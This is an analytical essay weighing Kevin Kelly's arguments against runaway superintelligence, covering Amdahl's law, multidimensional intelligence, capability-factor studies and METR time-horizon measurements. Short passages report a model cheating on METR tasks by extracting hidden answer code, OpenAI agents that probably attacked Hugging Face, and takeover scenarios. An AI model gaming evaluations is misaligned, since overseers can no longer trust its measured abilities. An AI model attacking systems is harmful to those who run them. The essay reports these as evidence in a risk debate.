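Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In a ten-year project with seven years of thinking and three of experiments, the share of time spent thinking, *p*, is 0.7. A machine that thinks a hundred times faster would finish the thinking in less than four weeks, but the experiments would still take three years, so the overall speedup, S, would be about 3.3. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise S only to 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

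People who take the risk seriously accept the arithmetic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss it in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. Replacing the horse with a car ten times faster cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

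They deny that the number of experiments is fixed. If better thinking halves the experiments in the ten-year project, the experiments take a year and a half, and S rises to about 6.4. If it cuts them to a hundredth, they take eleven days, and S is 100. Once a machine thinks a hundred times faster than people, making it think even faster adds little, and S depends almost entirely on how many of the experiments it can do without.

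The answer differs between fields. In mathematics *p* is close to 1 because a proof needs no laboratory, which may be one reason machines have advanced so quickly there. In a field where thinking takes a tenth of the time, even infinitely fast thinking would save only that tenth.

### Fewer and better experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, argues that people have often failed to make discoveries that were within their means. The Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. The Antikythera mechanism, built around 100 BC, used about thirty bronze gears to show the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. Nobody made anything as complex for more than 1,400 years. Perhaps a cleverer civilisation would have built balloons and comparable machines much sooner.

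These examples do suggest that a lack of thinking sometimes held up progress. But they rely on hindsight, since an idea looks obvious once someone has worked it out, and a Roman balloonist would still have had to build a few balloons that failed. The post also mentions a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from an image only six pixels by seven, which they could do because they had already seen many other pictures of him.

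*Think Twice* makes a better argument about the experiments themselves, which it says a machine could choose more carefully and run faster, in parallel, and with less material. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. That is the hundredfold reduction that brings S to 100, but the post gives no evidence for the figure. It also treats Kelly as if he thought enormously faster minds would have a negligible effect on science, when he had written that they would hopefully accelerate discovery significantly.

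The post gives good evidence about running experiments in parallel, describing a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. At that rate, testing a million compounds would take 652 rounds. But parallel machines don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last, or when an experiment consists mostly of waiting. Finding out whether a drug lets people live ten years longer takes at least ten years, however many people take it.

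A cleverer researcher might look for a change in the blood that predicts how long someone will live, which could give an answer in months. Checking that the prediction holds could then take decades, unless old blood samples and death records already contain the answer. The underlying disagreement between Kelly and his critics is about how often such records exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the answer is quite often. Their best example is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. They say eight years passed before the eclipse of 1919 tested the theory on new data, but that the delay didn't hold up science because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's did not. The history supports them even more than they suggest. The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein's prediction for the bending of starlight was only half the correct figure. By 1915 he had corrected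 it by reasoning, before anyone had managed to measure the bending.

Still, Einstein relied on decades of careful observations of Mercury, and the laws of his subject fit on a page. A cell is full of accidents of evolution that nobody could deduce from a law. The website's other main example, the Human Genome Project, is closer to the problems Kelly had in mind. Researchers noticed what was slowing them down, improved their methods and equipment, and mapped most of the genome in the last two years. They finished in thirteen years instead of fifteen and spent $300 million less than the planned $3 billion, a real saving but a small one compared with a hundredfold.

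Antibiotic research shows more clearly how much testing AI can save. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes and colleagues tested 2,335 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli* and trained a neural network on the results. The network then scored more than 107 million other molecules, and the researchers tested 23 of them. Eight, or about 35 per cent, worked against at least one kind of bacterium. About 5 per cent of the original compounds had stopped *E. coli* from growing, so the network raised the success rate roughly sevenfold. The comparison is loose, because the original set already included known antibiotics and the researchers tested the 23 against several species.

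If every stage of the ten-year project needed only a seventh of its experiments, S would be about 20, far above Kelly's ceiling, but the reduction applied only to an early stage. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both a target and a molecule for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and says it went from target to molecule in about eighteen months. It then had to test the drug in people. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reported the results of a twelve-week trial with 71 patients, more than four years after the company had picked the molecule. A trial that small can't establish that a drug works, so longer ones still had to follow.

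### Experiments that run on computers

In 2017 Kelly applied his argument to the intelligence explosion. He wrote that inventing better minds takes data, experiments, trial and error and "weird lines of questioning", so a machine can't invent its successor by thinking alone. This is a fair description of how AI companies work. Their researchers test ideas on small models and abandon most of them.

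But these experiments run on computers, so they don't have to wait for a cell to divide. A laboratory with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments, and the supply of chips is the main limit on AI research. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book contrasts software engineers, who test constantly because testing is cheap, with the builders of space probes, who can't do this and so spend years getting one machine right. AI research resembles software in this respect, although the largest training runs cost so much that they are becoming a little like space probes.

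Whether that limit prevents an explosion depends on whether the experiments keep getting shorter. Suppose a machine needs two years to design its successor, 1.4 for thinking and 0.6 for experiments, and each new machine thinks twice as fast. The steps take 2 years, 1.3, 0.95, 0.78 and so on, approaching 0.6. Progress becomes about three times faster and then levels off, as Kelly would expect. But if each machine also shortens the experiments by a tenth, all the thinking together takes at most 2.8 years and all the experiments at most 6. Any number of generations then fits into 8.8 years, which is an explosion. In reality something would run out long before that, but the example shows why a small repeated saving can matter more than a large one-time saving.

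In late 2008, soon after Kelly's essay appeared, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how fast machines could improve themselves. Yudkowsky's 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as a question about returns on investment, meaning how much extra ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Neither theory nor the history of evolution settled how large that return is.

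Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly the computation needed for training falls suggests that savings on experiments repeat, though its range is too wide to be sure. AI companies were also buying many more chips over the same period, which let them run more and larger experiments. Nobody knows how much of the saving came from those experiments, so nobody knows whether it would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing while researchers became much faster.

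In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether more research labour can make up for scarce computing power. They fitted two models of research to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the first model, labour could make up for the shortage, which would let an explosion start on existing chips. The second accounted for the growing size of the best AI models, on which researchers have to try their ideas, and there extra labour was of little use without more computing power. The two results support opposite conclusions, and data from four companies can't show which model is right.

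In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led an estimated 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It found no sustained twofold acceleration. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the rise is large enough to take seriously.

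The lack of a doubling fits Kelly's argument but only weakly supports it. Even if Claude's 26 per cent of the work had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, the research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). This is a rough estimate, because a share of the work isn't the same as a share of the time, and Claude presumably also helps with work that people lead. A much better test will come if machines lead nearly all of the work. If progress still hasn't doubled by then, Kelly will have been right about the research that matters most to the risk argument.

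### Whether slow means safe

"Because thinkism doesn't work, you can relax," Kelly wrote in the 2008 essay. The conclusion doesn't follow as easily as he suggests. Even at his maximum speedup of 3.33 times, a decade of research would take three years, which gives a legislature little time to notice a problem and agree on a law.

Thinkism is also a claim about discovery, and a machine might be dangerous without discovering anything. *against intelligence*, an essay on LessWrong, asked whether removing every thinking bottleneck would make science somewhat faster or exponentially faster. A reader replied that human-level machines using existing knowledge could already raise the whole world to rich countries' living standards and free everyone from work. Machines could also use existing knowledge to do harm. The OpenAI agents that probably attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without new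 scientific discoveries, and a machine could deceive people or take their money with methods that fraudsters have used for centuries.

Slow experiments may even favour an attacker. Insilico spent its years of trials largely on finding out whether its drug was safe and helped patients. People developing a vaccine also have to show that it is safe, while an attacker can release a dangerous virus without any such testing.

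Kelly's argument is more reassuring about the weekend takeover that the Singularity Institute described. A machine that needs laboratories also needs the people who run them, at least until robots can do the work. Those people can ask what an order is for, and Nick Bostrom's proposal for monitoring DNA synthesis relies on them doing so. This protection lasts as long as people remain suspicious, which they might not. If a machine had already helped to cure one cancer, many people would be willing to build it a laboratory to work on the next.

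If Kelly is right about thinkism, a sudden catastrophe is less likely, but a gradual one is still possible and people would have more time to prevent it. Kelly had more or less accepted this by 2017, when he wrote that he could be wrong, that the chance of a runaway superintelligence was "greater than zero", and that engineers should work out how to give machines values that match human ones. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which is worth spending some money to guard against but shouldn't govern policy on everything else. However, astronomers can estimate how often asteroids will hit the Earth by counting craters and tracking asteroids. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, so Kelly's "highly unlikely" is a judgement made without such data.

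## Kevin Kelly on whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kelly published "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" in Backchannel on 25 April 2017 because audiences at his talks kept asking whether computers would become so smart that humans would go extinct. The long essay mostly attacked the idea of a runaway superintelligence, though Kelly admitted at the end that one was possible. He compared believers to the Pacific islanders who saw aircraft deliver supplies during the Second World War and were still praying for more cargo decades later.

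Kelly thought the fear of superintelligence rested on five assumptions without evidence, and he answered each with what he called a heresy. The first was that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If that is right, the whole debate is confused, because superintelligence is defined by comparison with the best humans. The next three were that no mind is general-purpose, that human-like thought needs human-like matter, and that no dimension of intelligence is infinite. The fifth was his argument against thinkism.

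### Squirrels and centre fielders

Kelly complained that Bostrom and most technical people treat intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses higher up, and machines eventually beyond them. He thought this resembled the old picture of evolution as a ladder from fish to humans. Biologists now draw a branching disk with every living species on its outer edge, because a cockroach's ancestors have survived for as long as a person's. He challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has a measurement that would settle the ranking, and a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

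Kelly expected the same of machines. A calculator already beats people at arithmetic and a search engine beats them at memory, and he expected engineers to invent kinds of thinking that don't exist in biology. But he predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better". He wrote that after two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

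A post in The New Atlantis agreed with Kelly, arguing that there is no point in asking which animal is the most intelligent, because dogs read human voices and gestures in ways that chimpanzees can't, and crows use tools in ways that dogs can't. A postscript granted that people who are good at some mental tasks tend to be good at others, which turns out to be true of machines as well.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He considered it an open question whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but argued that "smarter" would still mean something if it does. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, for example, but every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than Felten because each of them beats him at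 every one of those skills.

Some invented scores out of ten show how this works:

| Skill | Professional A | Professional B | Amateur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Throwing | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Hitting accurately | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Hitting hard | 6 | 9 | 1 |

Which professional is better depends on how much each skill matters. B leads by 32 to 30 if all four skills count equally, but A leads by 48 to 46 if running counts triple. No choice of weights puts the amateur ahead of either. Kelly was right about the dog and the crow, which are like the two professionals, but it doesn't follow that no two minds can be ranked.

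Felten concluded that machines might pass people gradually, in one dimension after another, and that for quite a while machines and people would each be better at some things. A reader objected that everyone knows which skills make a centre fielder, but nobody has such a list for intelligence. The lack of a list is a problem both for anyone who claims that a machine has passed people in every respect and for anyone who feels safe, since nobody can name the skill that will keep people ahead.

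A superintelligence wouldn't need to outperform people at every cognitive task, since the definition requires only nearly all of them. Squirrels are far better than people at remembering where acorns are buried, but that doesn't stop people from cutting down the forest.

### The impossibility of large machines

Kelly's first argument had already appeared as a joke. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on 1 April 2017, offered seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Its co-authors included Anders Sandberg, who had commented on Lanier's manifesto, and the physicist Max Tegmark, whom Kelly named among the people worried about AI.

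The second proof is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless. The phrase might refer to height, weight, volume, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Since there are infinitely many measures, any machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller on others. According to a footnote, lamp posts do exceed human size in a narrow dimension, which parallels Kelly's concession that calculators are good at arithmetic.

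Another of the proofs is that a machine and a human together are always larger than the machine alone, so machines can only add to human largeness. Kelly made a serious version of this argument. He expected people to solve the hardest problems by inventing new kinds of thinking and combining them with their own. But adding a person may not improve thinking the way it always increases size, since a person who overrules a much stronger chess program will usually make the team play worse.

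The parody works because a container ship is larger than a person by any measure anyone would use, even though size has many dimensions. This shows that Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. It doesn't show that anyone will build a machine that exceeds people in intelligence as clearly as a container ship exceeds them in size. Container ships can already be observed, but such a machine can't.

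In their last footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues explain that they had to prove supersized machines impossible because many academics who worry about such machines already accept that they are unlikely to arrive soon. Those academics think distant or improbable dangers are still worth preparing for, as with seatbelts. By the end of his essay, Kelly held much the same view. He agreed with OpenAI's wider aims and disagreed mainly about the odds.

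### Trade-offs and budgets

Kelly's second heresy was that even human minds aren't general-purpose. They evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, and he thought they occupied only a corner of the space of possible minds. He thought machines would also be subject to the engineering rule that you can't optimise everything, so a general-purpose mind would do many things passably but each one worse than a specialist. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed the idea further, comparing mental abilities to sliders that are mostly linked, so that raising one lowers others.

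The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* accepts that no mind can be best at everything, but argues that the limits on human brains come largely from biology. A bigger brain would use more energy, give off more heat and have trouble fitting through the birth canal. Neurons much smaller than those in the human cortex would start firing at random. Evolution also rewarded being liked, which can be an easier way to survive than being right. An engineer designing a machine faces none of these constraints. The post adds that people's abilities mostly rise together, contrary to what Hoel's sliders would predict.

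How much a trade-off limits performance also depends on the total resources available. Suppose that skill in a field equals the units of effort put into it. A specialist with 100 units scores 100 in one field. A generalist who spreads 100 units over ten fields scores only 10 in each, as Kelly would expect. But a generalist with 2,000 units scores 200 in each and beats every 100-unit specialist. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large data centre can draw millions of times as much power, so people and machines may have very different resources. Kelly's rule still implies that the best machine for any one job will often be a specialised one, but that doesn't help people if they have to compete with both specialised and general machines.

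Hoel thought specialised machines would keep a general one in check. The post replies that somebody has to choose the specialists and interpret their results, and that a general machine may eventually do this better than people can. One commenter saw a more modest benefit in specialisation, reasoning that if a mind is a bundle of parts, engineers have to improve each part separately, so ability should grow gradually and in many places instead of leaping ahead in one machine. The commenter accepted that such machines would still overtake people.

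### Wet brains and finite minds

The third heresy concerns the Church–Turing thesis, which Kelly summarised as the claim that all computers are equivalent given unlimited memory and time. Many people who expect machine minds rely on it. Kelly pointed out that no real computer has unlimited memory or time, and that a late answer can be fatal. He concluded that only something very similar to human tissue could think very much like a human at a useful speed. He added that growing such tissue would be so expensive that making a person, which takes nine months, would be easier.

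He may be right about that, but he didn't consider it a weakness of machines, because he thought they would be valuable chiefly for thinking differently. He compared machine thinking to flight. Engineers gave up flapping wings for propellers and fixed wings, and produced what he called "alien flying". Brooks liked to point out that they took another century to land an aircraft on a branch. Even so, no bird can keep up with an airliner. Felten answered that all five heresies could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because it "only needs to outperform us".

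Kelly's point about time can also count in the machines' favour. Bostrom uses the term speed superintelligence for a mind that reasons about as well as a clever person but many times faster. If being late matters as much as Kelly said, people would be at a serious disadvantage against such a mind.

In the fourth heresy, Kelly observed that nothing physical, including temperature, space and speed, is known to be infinite, so intelligence presumably has a limit too. He then asked why that limit couldn't be "us", or only a short distance above us. The existence of a limit doesn't weaken the risk argument, because the limit could be far above human intelligence. Speed has a limit, but light travels more than twenty million times as fast as the fastest sprinter. The suggestion that humans may be at the maximum contradicts his own examples of arithmetic and memory. People could be closer to the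 limit in other respects, such as judgement. But if heat and the width of the birth canal stopped brains from growing, brains probably stopped well short of any limit on thought itself.

### Do machines' abilities rise together?

Kelly said that the discovery of a universal metric for intelligence would count against his view. Psychologists have something like one for people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, known as *g*, accounts for much of the difference between people. Researchers have since looked for a similar factor in language models by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, and calculating how much of the variation a single factor could explain. If the trade-offs Kelly described dominated, a model that was good at mathematics would tend to be bad at something else, and one factor wouldn't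 explain much.

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), covered 29 models and found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). These findings fit Kelly's view fairly well, although models that did well on one factor tended to do well on the others.

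Later studies found that language models' abilities were more closely related. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation among 591 models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The figure was 90 per cent in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), but that analysis had only 19 models and five benchmarks. The same paper reports a correlation of only 0.04 between writing code and a test of difficult general knowledge, but this exception is doubtful because the paper also gives 0.42 as its lowest correlation.

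These results count against the idea that a gain in one ability usually means a loss in another, but they are weaker evidence that intelligence is a single thing. The ten-benchmark study warns that many benchmarks may measure nearly the same ability, which would produce a general factor automatically. Models also differ enormously in size, which may make their scores rise together even if the abilities being tested are separate. If someone tested children aged five to fifteen on running, spelling and arithmetic, the scores would rise together because older children are better at all three, but running and spelling would still be different skills. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, had higher general scores, though with diminishing returns.

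The risk argument hardly depends on why the scores rise together. If building a larger model improves most of its abilities at once, machines will improve on many rows of Felten's table at the same time, even if the rows have nothing else in common.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* may be the closest thing to Kelly's universal metric. It combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which is useful for ranking models and comparing them over time. But the index is built on the assumption that one scale is adequate, so it can't prove that assumption. It also leaves out people, whose strengths follow a different pattern from those of models.

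Other evidence shows that the machines' abilities are still uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's agents succeeded on their own at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of tasks that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to serve finished models. These tasks are all parts of the same job, and a person who could write the serving code would probably have little trouble monitoring a training run.

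The differences are just as large between professions. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested agents on long, realistic tasks in eleven fields, and the best model completed only 12 per cent of them. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, every model scored zero in law. Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design and Gemini 4 Carbon in biology. Some of this unevenness does not reflect ability, because safety filters held back two of the models in three fields. GPT-6 Astra would have come first if those fields were excluded. The start-ups that wrote the tasks also sell training data to AI companies, so they have an interest in finding gaps.

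Kelly's prediction that no single machine would do everything better than humans still held in late 2026. But Felten had predicted the same for the period before machines pull ahead, and the gaps are closing quickly. Between March and October, OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent.

### From three and a half minutes to five hours

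Kelly also wrote that there was "zero evidence" that intelligence was increasing exponentially, "no matter how you measure it". He said AI was not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. As he had in 2014, he found exponential growth only in the resources that went into AI.

This time Kelly had also asked Ray Kurzweil, who replied that AI improves by levels and that each new level takes exponentially more computing power and complexity. So exponential progress in those inputs adds levels at a steady rate, Kurzweil said, and he was still comfortable with his date of 2029. Kelly thought this steady progress was almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

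METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed a measure of output in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and looked at how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled person takes. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

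METR's formula for the chance that a model completes a task is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon and β measures how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If *h* is 320 minutes and β is 0.6, the model should complete about 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 32 minutes.

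In its January table, METR (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase in 32 months, or one doubling about every five months. Both estimates are uncertain, but even with the top of the range for GPT-4 (6.9 minutes) and the bottom for Opus 4.5 (170 minutes), the horizon doubled about every seven months.

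This is the kind of evidence Kelly said he couldn't find, though nobody could have shown it to him in 2017, because METR's series starts with models from 2019.

### How far to trust the curve

The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and results differ in other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months. But horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to use a computer by looking at the screen. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

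Even within software, performance is somewhat uneven, which the average doesn't show. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The numbers are least reliable for the best models. In March METR (2026) explained that correcting a mistake in its statistical fit had cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was then 11 hours 59 minutes, but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR had made public. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that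 the people METR timed were a small and biased sample.

By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of METR's task suite, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Some models also cheated. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on its standard set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate difficult tasks.

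A correction of 20 per cent, or even a factor of two, makes little difference to a 91-fold increase. The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. METR needs tasks that a computer can grade, and developers can train models on such tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than METR's curve implies. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

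### What exactly is doubling?

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. That would be the doubling in power Kelly asked for, but METR doesn't claim it. The author who timed the coffee-making also wrote that "doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation". A model with twice the horizon may need half as many human interventions, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

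Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same increase anywhere on the thermometer. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Anyone who says that capability is growing exponentially or has hit a wall needs such a unit.

Kurzweil's levels show why the unit of measurement matters. If each level doubles the length of task that a model can complete, the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is six and a half levels, at a steady rate of one every five months. That progress is exponential in minutes but linear in levels, and the data can't determine which unit measures intelligence.

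Kelly argued that intelligence has no single scale, but in the same essay he said it was clearly not increasing exponentially. If there is no scale, that claim means as little as the claim that it was. He made a stronger argument when he asked for any measured output that doubled at regular intervals, but METR has since supplied one for software tasks.

The same difficulty affects a striking recent finding. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models were speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR, at Anthropic's request, spent eleven weeks checking this against the company's internal data. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), at least on tasks that are easy to measure. Part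 of the evidence was that Anthropic's test scores suddenly began to rise about twice as steeply. But "twice as steep" depends on the scale of the scores, which is Lewis's point. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

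A machine that can carry out a month-long attack on a computer network is a threat however its intelligence is measured, whether it counts as twice as smart as its predecessor or one level higher. The danger depends on which abilities are growing, and METR has begun to test some that are harder to grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Choosing what to research calls for the same kind of judgement, so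 machines that lack it will need people to direct the work on their successors.

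## Kevin Kelly's forecast of AI as a utility

Kelly, who believed that intelligence has many dimensions, also expected companies to sell machine intelligence over a network, as they sell electricity. Everyone else would add it to what they already made and did. He came to call this "cognification".

Kelly compared AI with electricity as early as 2009, when he answered Edge's annual question with *A New Kind of Mind*. He wrote that a small amount of real intelligence would improve almost any existing process, and that the change would be hundreds of times more disruptive than electrification. He thought how widespread the machines became mattered more than how clever they were. He developed the idea in two Wired articles, one on jobs in December 2012 and one on the causes of AI's recent progress in October 2014, and in his 2016 book *The Inevitable*.

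### Farmers, horses and robots

In *Better Than Human*, Kelly (2012) used farming as his main example. Two centuries earlier, 70 per cent of American workers lived on farms. Machines had since eliminated all but 1 per cent of those jobs but had also created hundreds of millions of jobs in new fields, such as appliance repair and web design. He predicted that automation would replace 70 per cent of existing occupations before the end of the century, and that people would again move on to new ones.

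Machines already did some jobs better than people, such as weaving cloth, and others that no person could do, such as making a computer chip. They also made people want new things. Kelly wrote that nobody in ancient Rome wished to watch cartoons while riding to Athens in climate-controlled comfort. Some of these new wants create jobs for people. Once a job becomes routine, a machine takes it over and the cycle starts again. Kelly divided the cycle into seven stages. In the first, a worker insists that no robot could do his job. By the last, he has lost that job, found a better one, and is glad that no robot could possibly do it.

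At the fourth stage, the robot does routine work flawlessly, but the worker has to train it for each new task. This delay keeps people ahead. Kelly's example of a modern robot was Baxter, which cost $22,000 and came from Rodney Brooks's company Rethink Robotics. A worker could teach Baxter a job by moving its arms through the motions. Programming and maintenance could bring the lifetime cost of an ordinary industrial robot to half a million dollars. Baxter made training cheaper, but somebody still had to train it for every job. It sold poorly, and the company closed in 2018.

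Kelly mentions in passing that machines also replaced farmers' work animals, which is a bad precedent for his forecast because horses didn't find new work when tractors arrived. People found new work because they could learn jobs that machines couldn't yet do. Whether they can keep doing so depends largely on how quickly machines learn new tasks.

### Intelligence on the grid

In the 2014 article, Kelly turned from robots to the intelligence that would run them. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Kelly's forecast that AI would be a "common utility", serving customers as much IQ as they wanted but no more than they needed. Kelly expected AI to be "supremely boring", like all utilities, even as it transformed the economy.

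Kelly gave three reasons why AI had begun to work after sixty years. Chips that do many calculations at once had become cheap, the internet had produced enormous amounts of training data, and researchers had found better ways to train networks with many layers. To illustrate the first, Kelly (2016) described how Andrew Ng's team at Stanford found in 2009 that graphics chips, designed for video games, could run neural networks. A cluster of these chips could work through a network with 100 million parameters in a day, while ordinary processors needed several weeks. Kelly saw no reason for these trends to stop, and he was right. More chips, more data and better algorithms still explain most of AI's progress.

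In his 2016 TED talk, *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*, Kelly described how electricity had turned a farmer's hand pump into an electric pump, and said AI would now turn it into a smart pump. He thought repeating this step for millions of other products would amount to a second industrial revolution. He told the audience they could already buy AI from Google at six cents for a hundred requests.

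Kelly expected few companies to sell AI, because a service with more users collects more data, which improves the service and attracts still more users. A New York Times column, reprinted in Business Standard as *Our machine masters* (2014), quotes his conclusion that such a company grows so fast that "it overwhelms any upstart competitors". This worried the columnist, who thought engineers at a few giant companies would gain vast, hidden power to steer people's choices. The ten biggest websites' share of American page views had already risen from 31 per cent in 2001 to 75 per cent in 2010.

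The strength of this loop depends on how much the extra data help. If every doubling of the data removes a tenth of a service's errors, a company with ten times as much data as its rival, or about 3.3 doublings, would make about 30 per cent fewer errors. That would win it many customers, but a rival with a better algorithm or more chips could make up the difference.

### Why a utility seemed safe

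This forecast gave Kelly a reason not to fear that a single AI would rule everything. He thought customers would pay for AI that did a job well, and that specialized AI would do it best. He wanted a self-driving car to be "inhumanly focused on the road", and a medical program never to wonder whether it should have majored in English. He considered self-awareness a liability in such products and thought engineers might have to work to keep it out. If customers also bought no more intelligence than each job required, limited machines would become common, and nobody would have a reason to pay for one that could run everything.

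The argument conflates self-awareness with breadth of knowledge. A car that broods over a quarrel is distracted, but a car with broad knowledge will probably drive better, because it can read a handwritten detour sign and understand what a police officer is shouting. So customers may well pay for breadth, even if they have no use for self-awareness. Leaving out self-awareness also doesn't make a machine safe, since an unconscious machine can still pursue a badly chosen objective.

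Electricity is also a poor model for the risk because it can't make plans. A meter shows how much intelligence a customer has bought, but not what it is doing. Once hospitals and banks run on a utility, nobody can easily switch it off. Kelly wrote that people would hardly notice AI except when it "blinks off". That is close to the dependence Kaczynski described in the passage that alarmed Bill Joy.

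### Six forecasts

Several of Kelly's forecasts are specific enough to grade. The first five below come from the 2014 article. The last comes from a quotation site that attributes it to Kelly without naming the original work, so it deserves less weight.

| Forecast | Due | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be "cheap, reliable, industrial-grade digital smartness running behind everything" | No date | Partly right | Companies sell AI through the cloud and charge by the amount used, but it still makes confident mistakes, and people talk to it directly |
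| The next 10,000 start-ups will "Take X and add AI" | No date | Right | Adding a language model to an existing product became a standard business plan |
| "99 percent of the artificial intelligence that you will interact with" will be "nerdily autistic, supersmart specialists" | 2024 | Partly right | Narrow systems were still everywhere, but the most important new products were general |
| AI will have "an oligarchy of two or three large, general-purpose cloud-based commercial intelligences" | No date | Partly right | A small group of companies leads, but it has more than three members, and some rivals give their models away |
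| The most premium AI services "will likely be advertised as consciousness-free" | No date | Wrong | The leading companies don't sell their models this way |
| "By 2026, Google's main product will not be search but AI" | 2026 | Wrong | Search advertising still earns Google more than selling AI does, although a model now writes the answers to many searches |

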